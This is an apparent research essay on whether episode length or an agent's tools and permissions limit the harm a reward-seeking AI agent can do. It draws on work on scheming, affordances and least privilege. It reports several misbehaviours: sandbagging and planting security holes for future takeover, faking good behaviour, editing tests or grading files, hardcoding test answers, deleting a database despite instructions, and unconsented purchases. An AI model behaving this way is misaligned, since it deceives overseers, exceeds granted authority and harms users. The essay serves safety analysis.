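# How far tools and permissions, rather than episode length, limit the harm an episode-limited AI agent can do

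## Reward-seeking agents, episodes and the case that short episodes are safer

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring the results of its actions. An algorithm adjusts the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that actions like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward. One use of the method is to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into agents that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Some AI safety researchers think that agents trained this way may come to want the reward itself. How much harm such an agent could do depends on how far ahead it looks and on what it has the means to do.

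For example, a developer gives a coding agent some code that contains a bug and a set of automated tests. The agent opens a file, searches for a function, changes six lines, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Each output that does something, such as a command or an edit, is an action. After, say, forty actions, the agent stops. A grading program counts the tests that now pass, and a second model, trained on human judgements, may add a score for the quality of the code. The training algorithm uses the total to make all forty actions slightly more or less likely in similar circumstances. The developer then restores the original code and the next attempt begins.

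*Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Shin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of an episode as a sequence of interactions between agent and environment that ends when the agent reaches a final state or a preset length runs out. Developers choose that length. Shorter episodes let them fit more episodes into the same amount of data, which gives the agent a wider range of situations to learn from but shows less of what happens in the long run. Whether episode length matters for safety depends on what the agent is trying to achieve.

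### Reward-seekers and schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the most detailed account of that question. Carlsmith notes that giving a reward takes several steps. Instruments collect information about what the model did, an evaluator (a person, a program or another model) turns the information into a score, a computer stores the score, and the algorithm uses it to change the weights. A model might aim at any of these steps. For example, it might aim for the evaluator's approval or for a large number in the database. During training the steps move together closely enough that Carlsmith groups them as "reward on the episode", but warns that models aiming at different steps could behave quite differently in other settings.

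A reward-seeker is a model whose final goal is high reward on the current episode, and which understands its training well enough to pursue that goal deliberately. A schemer performs well in training as a way to gain power, for itself or for other AI systems, after the episode has ended. The two are like engineers who work for good performance reviews and care little about the widgets they make, where the reward-seeker simply likes good reviews and the schemer wants the raise that follows so it can buy a house. Here, a model "wants" something if it makes and carries out plans to achieve it, using some picture of the world. Carlsmith assumes that the models in question do this, but acknowledges that the assumption could be false.

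In an ordinary coding task, nobody could tell a reward-seeker from a schemer. Both would fix the bug, and both might quietly rewrite the tests if that scored higher and went unnoticed. They behave differently when getting reward now conflicts with gaining power later. Suppose developers want to know whether a model can break into a particular computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. They can easily check the result and give full reward for success, so a reward-seeker has every reason to do its best. A schemer may fail on purpose to hide what it can do. Developers could also run an honest test, in which they credibly offer high reward for plainly bad behaviour. A reward-seeker should take the offer even if the developers will retrain it afterwards, while a schemer has a motive to decline so that it stays undetected.

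Reinforcement learning need not produce either kind of model. It makes rewarded actions more likely but doesn't determine which objective, if any, the system develops. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins may end up aiming for gold coins, reward, or something else that coincided with both. Carlsmith still considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis, because a model that aims at reward will score well in almost any training situation. A model that aims to satisfy its curiosity will eventually meet a case where doing so reduces its reward, and training will then select against that aim. Carlsmith's rough estimate of the chance of scheming is about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that knows it is in training, somewhat exceeds human ability and has learned by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

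Existing systems provide suggestive evidence of reward-seeking. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen reports that current AI systems routinely write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on the data meant for testing them, and play down problems in their own work. Mallen uses "fitness-seeking" for a broader family of motives that centre on doing well in training and evaluation, of which reward-seeking is the best known. He describes the misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent. A model can also learn to write answers into its code as a habit, without being motivated by reward. To distinguish habit from motive, experimenters need to see what the model does when it believes that nobody is monitoring it, or that the graders prefer something unusual. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026)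 explains that this is hard because experimenters must first get the model to hold the false belief. Reward-seeking therefore remains a plausible but unconfirmed hypothesis about present and future systems.

### What counts as one episode

If a reward-seeker cares only about the current episode, how far ahead it has reason to plan depends on when the episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that people usually conflate.

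The intuitive episode is whatever natural-looking unit the developer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user or an attempt at fixing a bug. The incentivized episode depends on how the training works, and is the span of time after a given action beyond which training does not directly push the model to care about consequences. Training that runs from 1 January to 1 July cannot have an incentivized episode longer than six months, because nothing that happened later could have affected the weight updates. The span may well be much shorter. Carlsmith's argument about reward-seekers uses the incentivized episode throughout.

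A model's goals can extend beyond the incentivized episode. A model rewarded for the coins it gathers in ten minutes could learn to pursue as many coins as possible for all time, and score just as well. This makes schemers possible. It is also why the case for short episodes applies specifically to reward-seekers, whose goals by definition end with the episode.

Developers can easily mistake one kind of episode for the other. Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The developer calls each day an episode, but if training produces an agent that gives up its own point for the next day's 10, the real episode is longer than a day.

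Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already run a version of this with very simple learners. Their agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each side does better by betraying the other although both do better if neither does, against its own previous move. The rewards are these:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
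|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last round, defecting earns it half a point more immediately but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The experimenters then set the discount factor, the weight that the algorithm gives to later rewards, to zero. In theory, this makes each round its own episode, so the agent should defect.

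With REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that directly raises the probability of rewarded actions, it did. Two other arrangements gave a different result. In population-based training, many learners run side by side, and the experimenter periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations trained this way often learned to cooperate. Each learner still counted only its present reward, but selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had left them in a better position when they were scored.

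The other exception was Q-learning, which involves no such selection. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between successive actions. An agent that tends to repeat itself cooperates mostly after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects mostly after defecting, which earns −1/2. The previous action causes this difference in reward, but the agent attributes it to the current action, so cooperating can come to look about as good as defecting.

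These agents had no plans or beliefs, and in the REINFORCE and population experiments the whole policy was a single number, so the experiment can't show what an advanced model would want. It does show that a developer can set the horizon to one step, and apparently succeed, while the training method still rewards behaviour for its later benefits. Krueger and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Moving learners between copies of the game, so that a different learner gets the benefit of each act of cooperation, brought cooperation close to the baseline in most settings. This failed in their larger simulation of a news recommender.

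Language models can also have incentives that extend beyond an apparent episode, and these can be just as hard to spot. Carlsmith notes that the usual design of these models gives them an incentive in training to spend some effort on words further ahead, so the prediction of a single word may be too short to count as an episode. Developers may also revise the reward for an old episode once they know how the work turned out. A model could learn from this to care that nobody ever edits its score, and Carlsmith points out that such a model would have a reason to gain and keep power indefinitely, however brief the original task.

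Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, January 2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode need not match a single transcript. If developers ask an agent to check its finished work for mistakes, and reward the checking separately, the checking is a new episode even though it follows in the same conversation. If several agents in separate sessions contribute to one project and receive one reward for the result, all their actions belong to one episode. Under this definition, an episode's length is its number of actions, so a long episode can take little time. For example, an agent that issues a command every two seconds takes 1,800 actions in an hour.

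### Why a short episode should limit the danger

Carlsmith asks us to suppose that for at least six months no AI system will be able to take over from humans or seize control of the process that assigns its reward. A reward-seeker whose episodes last less than six months then has no incentive to help prepare for either event, because any benefit would come after its episode ends, and it doesn't care about anything after that. This would be true even if the model were clever, indifferent to human interests and fully aware of what was being planned.

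Suppose a coding agent works on an AI company's software and could hide a security hole that a later system might use to escape. A schemer might do this for the later benefit. A reward-seeker would have no such reason, because hiding the hole would take effort and risk detection without earning any reward before its episode ended. For the same reason, it would have no motive to design safety research to fail in ways that suit a future takeover. It may still hand in research that merely looks good, since appearances earn the reward and weak supervisors may miss the faults. Carlsmith compares such research to software that impresses a naive, non-technical supervisor despite its bugs, and contrasts it with software built specifically to embezzle from the company behind the supervisor's back.

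Short horizons can even give a reward-seeker reason to report other AI systems that are planning a takeover, if it has evidence of the plan and would earn more reward by reporting it. In Redwood Research's later essay, Mallen makes a similar point about copies of the same model, arguing that one reward-seeking copy would readily expose another to raise its own score. A plan that needs a thousand short episodes therefore needs the help of a thousand agents with no stake in one another's success. This makes such a plan harder but doesn't rule it out, and Mallen regards collusion between episodes as a serious concern.

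An agent that wants to make between three and five paperclips before five o'clock today can get nearly everything it wants without seizing anything, unlike an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible across all of time. Carlsmith admits that this kind of "ambition" is hard to define, and that a modest goal can still lead a powerful optimiser to extreme measures, such as taking over vast computing resources to check a sum over and over. But for systems that are not arbitrarily powerful, a nearby deadline plausibly removes much of the reason for drastic action.

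Short episodes may also make training less likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith suspects that a model trained on tasks that last months will get more practice in thinking about distant consequences, and so develop more of the mental abilities that a long-term goal could use. The support for this is thin, and Carlsmith calls part of it a very hazy intuition. Still, the report lists training on shorter tasks among the fairly simple ways to reduce the risk.

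The safety advantages of short episodes shrink as episodes lengthen. A reward-seeker with a month-long episode has a reason to support any seizure of the reward process that would increase its reward within the month. If humans would shut it down partway through on discovering its motives, it also has a reason to fake good behaviour until the end. Over a long enough episode, this concealment closely resembles scheming. Training on month-long episodes still gives a model no direct reason to care about the distant future. But commercial incentives favour long tasks. A company that wants an agent to raise its profits over the next year has a reason to train it over a similarly long horizon, which weakens the safeguard.

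Mallen's version of the case concerns how much an agent can do, while Carlsmith's concerns when the benefits arrive. Taking over is hard in a small number of actions, so disempowering humanity can be an agent's best route to a high reward only if its episode contains enough actions to do it, or if agents in different episodes work together. An agent rewarded as soon as it has built one training environment will probably not have had the chance, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode might. The two versions support each other, because a plan could fail to tempt a reward-seeker either because its benefits arrive too late or because it takes more steps than the agent has.

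Mallen therefore asks, in the earlier Redwood Research essay, how long an agent thinks its episode is when it has dangerous affordances, meaning resources or opportunities for affecting the world. The agent's belief matters because a reward-seeker plans over the horizon it thinks it has. That horizon may be fairly clear during training. Once the agent is doing real work, perhaps with no further training, it may be unclear what "reward on the current episode" refers to. Mallen thinks such an agent might act as though it were still in training, but considers the question ambiguous. A developer who has trained an agent only on short tasks cannot assume that it will keep seeing its work as a series of short tasks.

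Developers can at least push in that direction. Redwood Research proposes using many agents with narrow assignments, such as making one part of training more efficient on a small share of the budget, instead of one agent assigned to advance the frontier of AI. Each agent would have less to gain from undermining its supervisors on a large scale. The drawback, familiar from bureaucracies, is that each agent can meet its own target while the common project suffers. Mallen expects companies to accept this drawback only if they have seen enough serious misbehaviour from agents with larger assignments.

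At the limit of this line of thought stands an agent that cares about a single action. Mallen calls it a return-on-the-action seeker. In many forms of reinforcement learning the algorithm does not reinforce every action by the same total. It reinforces the action at time *t* according to the return from that point:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at time *t*, and γ is the discount factor, which Krueger and colleagues set to zero. A model might come to want a high return only for its current action, without caring about the returns of its earlier or later actions. If the developer gives one undiscounted reward at the end of the task, as is common with language models, every action has the same return, and the agent behaves just like an ordinary reward-seeker. Unlike an ordinary reward-seeker, though, it has reason to help its other actions succeed only when that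 also raises the current action's return, and Mallen thinks it is nearly impossible to take over with one action alone. The agent could still coordinate across several actions, because once it controlled the reward, it could raise the returns of the actions that helped while giving up almost nothing. Mallen therefore finds the agent's focus on its current action only partly reassuring.

Carlsmith and Mallen are mainly concerned with takeover, the largest harm an AI system could do and perhaps the one that takes the most preparation. The rival claim, which also covers smaller harms, is that what an episode-limited agent can do depends mainly on its tools, credentials, money, computing power and network access, and less on how long its episode lasts. On this view, a short task with real permissions can be more dangerous than a much longer one in a sealed test environment.

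## What counts as an affordance

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) defines an affordance as any resource or opportunity for influencing the world that a system's environment makes available to it. Examples include tools, credentials, money, computing power and network access. The model's own skills don't count, so a terminal that runs commands is an affordance, but knowing how to write them is not.

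### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

What a system can do depends on both its skills and its affordances, so Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish three senses in which a system "can" do something. The coding agent that fixes a bug in forty actions illustrates all three.

Before the developer starts the agent, its model is a file on a disk and does nothing. Its absolute capabilities are still large, because they include everything it could do with any hypothetical set of affordances. They might include fixing the bug, sending an email and renting a server.

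The developer then loads the model and connects it to a terminal on a machine that holds the code and the tests but has no internet connection. The agent's contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. It can read and edit the files and run programs on that machine. It can write an email but has no way to send it.

Suppose a configuration file on the machine contains an administrator's password, and an administrator can switch on the internet connection. The agent could read the file, use the password to open the connection, and send the email. Sending email is then one of its reachable capabilities, which are the things it could do with its present affordances and any others it could eventually obtain. Sharkey and colleagues give the simpler example of a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers itself but can browse to an online calculator.

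Each kind of capability contains the one before it:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

New affordances enlarge the contextual and reachable sets but not the absolute set. The definition of reachable capabilities uses the word "eventually" and has no time limit, but an episode adds one. An agent that must stop after ten actions can use a new affordance only if it obtains it in fewer than ten. Its reachable set therefore depends partly on episode length, while its contextual set doesn't.

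Sharkey and colleagues use a separate term, propensities, for what a system is inclined to do. A tendency to seek reward on the episode would be one example.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) use these terms differently in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They count the language model, its instructions and its memory among an agent's affordances. By "capability" they mean an action the agent can carry out on its own with the tools it has, such as running code or making a payment. This is closer to a contextual capability than an absolute one, because disconnecting the agent's payment account would remove its capability to make payments.

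### Why the line between training and deployment matters less

Developers and auditors often distinguish between an AI system's training, when it is still changing, and its deployment, when people use it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this distinction matters for risk only because it roughly tracks affordances, which are the more direct cause. A deployed model usually has much more contact with the world than one in training.

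The exceptions show why they prefer to look at affordances. In offline training, the model learns to predict a fixed body of data that the developer collected in advance. The model may become far more skilled, but its outputs affect almost nothing, so its contextual capabilities barely change. In online training, the data come from the model's interactions with an environment, which must offer some affordances for the model to act in it. The reinforcement learning that might produce reward-seekers is usually online. An agent that practises on live websites could do harm before deployment. Conversely, a deployed model that transcribes old letters on an isolated computer may have fewer affordances than it had in training.

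Part of this argument is true by definition, because Sharkey and colleagues count the number of people a system deals with, and the extent to which other systems incorporate it, among its affordances. The main change at deployment is therefore a change in affordances. Deployment can also change other things, such as what a reward-seeker takes its episode to be. But the practical advice doesn't depend on settling how much of the argument is definitional. They recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances, whether or not the change coincides with a release.

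The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary European code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models, similarly separates affordances from capabilities and propensities when it lists sources of risk. It classes long-horizon planning as a capability and power-seeking as a propensity. It lists access to tools, computing power and physical systems under affordances and other sources, together with the level of human oversight and the number of users. Companies that sign the code agree to run light tests throughout a model's life. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows them to schedule these tests by affordances, as well as by time or the amount of training.

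### Affordances, permissions and deployment context

An agent can have access to something without authority to use all of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, describe an AI system that can open a social media site and read the posts but may not publish any. The site is an affordance, and a permission is an authorisation that determines how the system may use it. A system can also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, in which case it can't publish until someone provides one.

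Stix and colleagues add a third element, the deployment context, which combines a system's purpose with the setting in which it works. An army might use one system to transcribe archived documents and another to select targets. Both work in the same setting, but only the second system's purpose makes a malfunction likely to have severe consequences.

They focus on these outside factors because researchers don't agree on which capabilities or propensities would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level those would become dangerous. A government or company can restrict a system's access today without waiting for researchers to agree.

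- **For the deployment context:** decide whether the stakes are high, and work out how a failure could spread to connected systems.
- **For each affordance:** check whether the task needs it. Consider every action it would make possible and what could go wrong, then use permissions to narrow it as far as is feasible.
- **For each permission:** grant the minimum that the task needs, and weigh the benefit of a broader permission against the loss of human oversight.
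- **For affordances and permissions alike:** allow for the chance that a more advanced system will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

Stix and colleagues apply the steps to an assistant that manages a personal inbox. Its developer proposes to give it an email connection, a view of the user's calendar, internet access and the user's files, along with permission to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. The assistant doesn't need internet access to answer emails. It also doesn't need permission to delete messages to tidy the inbox, because it can archive them instead, which the user can undo more easily.

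The remaining items still need narrowing. An assistant that can open any file and send email could attach a confidential document to a message. The developer could restrict the assistant to one folder that only the user can add files to, require approval before each message is sent, or let only the user attach files. The calendar could show the assistant only when the user is busy. Each restriction makes the assistant a little less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to push companies to grant broader access as systems improve.

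A developer can express a permission as an instruction or enforce it with software. If the assistant's instructions forbid it to delete emails but its account allows deletion, deleting them is still one of its contextual capabilities. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. An instruction may change what an agent is inclined to do, but only an enforced permission limits what a reward-seeker could do if breaking the instruction raised its reward.

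### Least privilege

The advice to grant only what the task needs comes from computer security, where people call it the principle of least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which it applies to agents. For the email assistant, they might look like this:

| Level | What the developer restricts | Possible rule for the email assistant |
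|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the agent can see | No web browser |
| Call | Whether the present step needs the tool | No sending while it summarises the inbox |
| Argument | The recipient, file or amount in a request | Replies go only to people already in the conversation |
| Data | How much of a tool's output comes back | The calendar returns busy times without details |
| Delegation | What authority a helper agent receives | A helper that summarises emails cannot send them |

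*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as part of its standing authority, whether or not the agent uses it. On this view, showing an agent a dangerous tool in case it is needed already gives the agent power, so the developer should reveal the tool only when the task requires it and someone has authorised its use.

In practice, software often has far more authority than the principle allows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a security company's finding that the accounts it studied across several cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8 per cent of which had more authority than they needed. These figures concern ordinary software accounts and workflows, but developers often connect agents to the same services.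 An agent summarising the open issues in one repository needs only two read-only tools for that repository, but a typical GitHub credential may allow much more.

Agents also tend to use more powerful tools than they need. In 544 test scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30 per cent of the time. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, training gives an agent no reason to prefer the weaker of two tools that both work, so this behaviour need not reflect any wish for power. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes additional training that teaches agents to tolerate temporary errors and to use a more powerful tool only as a last resort. That may improve an agent's habits, but it leaves the powerful tool within its contextual capabilities.

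### Tools, credentials, money, compute and network access

A **tool** is a piece of software that an agent can call, such as a file editor, a search engine or a program that runs code. The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do, because one call can return a number from a calculator or start a script that sends ten thousand emails. Khoo and colleagues observe that a single GitHub connector lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit its own code, whereas several competing search tools all allow much the same thing.

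The main limits on a tool are the inputs it accepts and where it runs. Developers often run code in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. Outside a sandbox, an agent can use a tool to gain most other affordances. For example, it can use a browser to reach a cloud provider's order page, or a code runner to write new tools.

A **credential** is a password, key or token that another system accepts as proof of authority. One action may be enough to log in, and everything the account can do then falls within the agent's contextual capabilities. The owner can limit a credential by narrowing what it gives access to, setting an expiry date, requiring a second form of identification or revoking it. But using a credential doesn't use it up, and an agent that can read it can copy it. Some credentials yield further affordances. Stix and colleagues give the example of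 access to cloud account creation and credential management, which lets a system allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. An agent with a credential for a firewall, the software that blocks unwanted connections, can likewise use it to gain network access.

**Money** is easier to cap. An agent can use it to buy goods, rent a machine or hire a person, but only up to the account's balance or spending limit. The owner can also require approval for each purchase, and a seller can refuse the order or ask for proof of identity. Training an agent to ask first is less dependable. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before buying anything. Money can readily buy paid tools and computing power, which cloud providers sell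 by the hour, but it can buy credentials only if someone is willing to sell access.

Computing power, or **compute**, does little by itself. An agent can start a huge calculation or launch hundreds of copies of a program with one action, but the results affect nothing beyond the machine if it has no outside connection and nobody reads them. Compute matters more in combination with other affordances, because it lets an agent act faster and do many things at once. Quotas, budgets and time limits on jobs restrict it. An agent could in principle use compute to do paid work, but it would need a customer, a network connection and somewhere to receive the payment.

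**Network access** lets an agent exchange data with other machines. In one request, it can publish a file, submit a form or download a program. The operator can restrict the connection to a list of approved addresses or block uploads. An agent whose uploads are blocked can still send information out by putting it in the web address of a page it requests. Network access can also provide new tools, such as an online calculator, and many credentials and payment accounts are useless without it.

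Because an agent can use one affordance to gain another, a developer can't judge a restriction in isolation. A strict quota on computing power achieves little if the agent also has a company payment card and can reach a cloud provider. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that an advanced agent should have to ask a person before it uses the internet, spends money, creates new copies of itself or runs code. This would put a human check on most of the ways an agent could gain further affordances. Gaining them also takes actions, so a short episode can end before the agent finishes.

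### People, passwords and graders

A model that only writes text still has affordances, because people read what it writes. Sharkey and colleagues include computer monitors, "and the people looking at them", among the interfaces through which a system acts. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot how to repair a server and pastes its commands into a terminal without reading them. The chatbot can then, in effect, do anything the engineer has permission to do. If the engineer checks every command, the chatbot's effective power is limited to the commands that get past the check. The engineer is an affordance in both cases, and how large an affordance depends on the engineer's authority and care.

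This makes the concept broad, since any model with a reader now has an affordance, but it is still useful because readers differ in what they can do. A model can do less by advising a student with no access to a power station than by giving the same advice to someone who operates one. Sharkey and colleagues also describe a highly capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal where researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large if it could persuade the researchers to give it internet access. This hypothetical example assumes that the system is unusually persuasive and that the developer lets the researchers grant access on their own authority.

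Read access to a file that contains a password is harder to classify. If the agent can connect to the system that accepts the password, logging in is a reachable capability before the agent opens the file and a contextual one once it has read the password. If it can't connect, the password is harmless. Reading the file takes only one action, so in practice a developer should treat a password in a readable file as if the agent already had it. The risk of "read-only" access depends as much on what the files contain as on what the agent can do to them.

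Write access to the agent's own grading is also an affordance under the definition, because grading is part of the agent's environment. A coding agent might be able to edit the tests that determine its score, or the file where a program stores the result. The direct effect on the outside world may be tiny, perhaps one changed number on the developer's machine. But for a reward-seeker it could be the most valuable affordance, because it offers high reward without any of the work. An affordance's value to an agent can therefore differ widely from the harm it allows. If the agent edits its score, the immediate harm is that the developer trusts bad code and the training algorithm reinforces the editing. Removing this access wouldn't make the agent less useful, since no honest solution to the task requires it.

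### Why a list of permissions can understate what an agent can do

Developers who follow the advice so far will have a list of what they have granted the agent. Even if every entry is accurate, the list can leave out much of what the agent can do.

Broad permissions include narrower ones. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' access in which permission to read a calendar for 2026 includes October 2026. If the user grants the whole year first, the system flags a later request for October as redundant. If the user grants October first and then the year, both entries remain on the list. A user who then deleted the October entry might think the agent could no longer read that month, even though the entry for the year still allows it.

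The same thing happens on a larger scale with credentials. An owner may create one for a single purpose and forget that it also gives access to much else. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it. That disuse gives some protection when the holders are human, since an employee who doesn't know that an old key opens the payroll database will probably never try it. An agent searching for any way to complete its task may well try it, and can test many keys in the time a person takes to test one.

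An agent may also get another program to act for it. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with less authority tricks it into misusing its authority. For example, an agent that can't read the customer database might be able to send questions to a reporting program that can. The database doesn't appear among the agent's permissions, but the agent can still get its contents unless the reporting program checks who is asking. The agent can also be the deputy, as when an attacker's email tricks it into forwarding private files to a stranger.

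Permissions that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this in a simple mathematical model that represents a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, certain capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, contains the set itself and everything added by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing from a list of forbidden outcomes.

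The proof needs only three elements. Put in terms of the email assistant, let *r* be the ability to read private files, *s* the ability to send email to outsiders, and *f* the forbidden outcome that a private file reaches an outsider. There is one rule, that *r* and *s* together produce *f*. Then:

cl({r}) = {r}

cl({s}) = {s}

cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}

An assistant that can both read files and send email can leak the files, though either permission alone is safe. A reviewer who assessed each permission separately would approve both and so allow the leak. Combining two safe sets of permissions can create a new danger only if some capability requires at least two others. If every capability followed from a single earlier one, anything the two sets could reach together would already be within reach of one of them.

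Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that security specialists have known for decades that combined privileges can be dangerous. The theorem shows that separate checks can't guarantee safety, but not how often they fail. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6 per cent contained a step that depended on more than one earlier capability. Such steps are usually part of normal work, as when a travel agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking to issue an itinerary. The figure suggests that combinations are common, but it doesn't measure harm.

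Spera's model also gives some support for least privilege. Under this model, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe, so removing a capability never creates a new danger. This follows from the assumption that capabilities only add to one another and never block one another. But real systems include approval steps and monitors that block actions, and removing one can make a system less safe. The model therefore applies better to the capabilities an agent is given than to the controls around it.

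Checking for dangerous combinations of tools is quick once someone has written down all the rules, but writing them down is difficult. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools and more than a million possible combinations, and a check will miss any danger that nobody has written a rule for. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the concern to organisations that run several agents, where one agent may be able to read confidential records while another can contact customers. The paper proposes examining such arrangements at the design stage to find the ones that need an approval step or narrower permissions.

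Two reward-seeking agents with separate rewards have little reason to pool their permissions on purpose, but they could still do so by accident if the first puts confidential details in a report and the second sends the report out. If they share a reward, each has a reason to use what the other can do.

### The objection that duration is easier to measure

A reasonable argument for limiting episode length is that it is easy to measure. A developer can count an agent's actions and stop it after fifty. Nobody has a comparable unit for affordances. It is unclear, for example, whether a payment card with a £500 limit is more or less dangerous than read access to a hospital's records. If such comparisons can't be made, a rule that limits "affordances" may be too vague to enforce, and companies could claim to follow it whatever they did.

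The literature largely supports the point about measurement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. It recommends counting wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, which makes a single score even less likely. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the consequential capabilities of AI systems as a quantity in an equation, but admit that this quantity has no agreed measure and that the equation is shorthand for an idea.

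Several partial measures exist. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) labels each tool with a privilege cost out of ten, such as 3 for one that writes data and 8 for one that administers a system. Among the other recent attempts it describes, FORTIS grades an agent's choice of tools on a five-level scale, GrantBox measures how often agents misuse privileges under attack, and Ajar measures how much privilege remains open after a defence is in place. AuthBench has models draw up the smallest set of permissions for a task. These measures help compare tools or defences within one test, but they don't put the payment card and the hospital records on a common scale. A tool rated 8 is also not necessarily twice as dangerous as one rated 4.

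A developer can limit affordances without such a scale. Spending limits, computing quotas, expiry dates and lists of approved addresses are exact. Under least privilege, the developer only has to judge whether the task needs a particular permission. The email assistant doesn't need to delete messages, so the developer can withhold that permission without measuring how dangerous it is. Some comparisons between agents are also straightforward. If one agent has everything another has plus a payment card, it can do at least as much harm, other things being equal. Comparison is harder when each agent has something the other lacks.

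Episode length is also harder to measure than the objection implies. The number of actions in a log may not match the length of the episode that training has created. A single action can start a program that runs for a week, so even a precise count of actions is only loosely related to harm.

A limit on the number of actions can help even if the developer hasn't listed everything the agent can access. If the developer overlooks a password in a configuration file, a list of permissions that omits it won't help. Stopping the agent after ten actions gives some protection, although reading the file and logging in may take only two.

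## What ends when an episode ends

A "short" episode can mean that the agent takes few actions, that its goals concern only the near future, or that its effects soon disappear. Any one of these can be true without the other two. An episode with few actions can also last a long time, since an agent can wait a week between two of them.

The schemer that hides a security hole for a later AI system might need only three actions, but both its motive and the effect of those actions reach far into the future. It may hope that the later system will use the hole in two years, and the hole stays in the code until somebody finds it.

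An agent that cares only about the current episode can still take many actions. Suppose a company has an agent answer customers' emails all year and rewards each reply separately, as soon as the agent sends it. Under Mallen's definition, each reply is its own episode. A reward-seeker in this job cares only about the reply it is writing, but it may still send 200,000 replies over the year, and customers will act on what they read.

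An agent's effects don't last if someone erases them. A schemer might take 50,000 actions running a simulated business on an isolated machine, hoping throughout to gain power years later. If the developer then wipes the machine, discards the transcript and doesn't train on the run, almost nothing the schemer did remains. Training on the run would preserve one effect, a change to the weights that later copies of the model would inherit.

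Neither Carlsmith's case for short episodes nor Mallen's implies that the effects will be brief.

### Indifference to the aftermath

Suppose an agent has ten actions to make a slow program pass a speed test. It finds that the program loads a large table of old customer orders, so it deletes the table and gets full reward. The orders are still missing after the episode ends.

Other effects get worse after the agent stops. An agent stuck on an error might post the error log to a public help forum without removing a password from it. The developer can delete the post, but not the copies that strangers have already made. Or the agent might start a script that sends requests to another company's server every second and leave it running after finishing its task, so the number of requests keeps growing.

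A reward-seeker has no reason of its own to prevent or repair any of this. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, which maximises the expected sum of the rewards left in its episode. That sum excludes anything that happens after the last reward, however good or bad.

Suppose the agent could either delete the table immediately or copy it somewhere safe before deleting it. If both plans earn the same reward, the agent may choose either. But if making the copy uses up an action that the agent might need, deleting the table without a copy has a slightly higher expected reward, and the agent will prefer it even if somebody else suffers an enormous loss.

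The same indifference makes repair easier. Once its episode has ended, a reward-seeker has no motive to keep the damage in place, so it won't resist a developer who restores the table from a backup or stops the script. A schemer might resist if the damage served its plans. The lack of resistance helps only if the damage can be repaired, and the damage from a leaked password may not be.

Developers can also give the agent a reason to avoid damage by checking for missing records and scripts that are still running before they assign the reward. The agent then loses reward for any damage they find. It still has no reason to avoid damage that they miss or that appears only later, such as a thief using the password after a month. Waiting a month to assign the reward would cover that case, but it would also give the agent a reason to care about outcomes a month ahead.

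### An episode as a region of space and time

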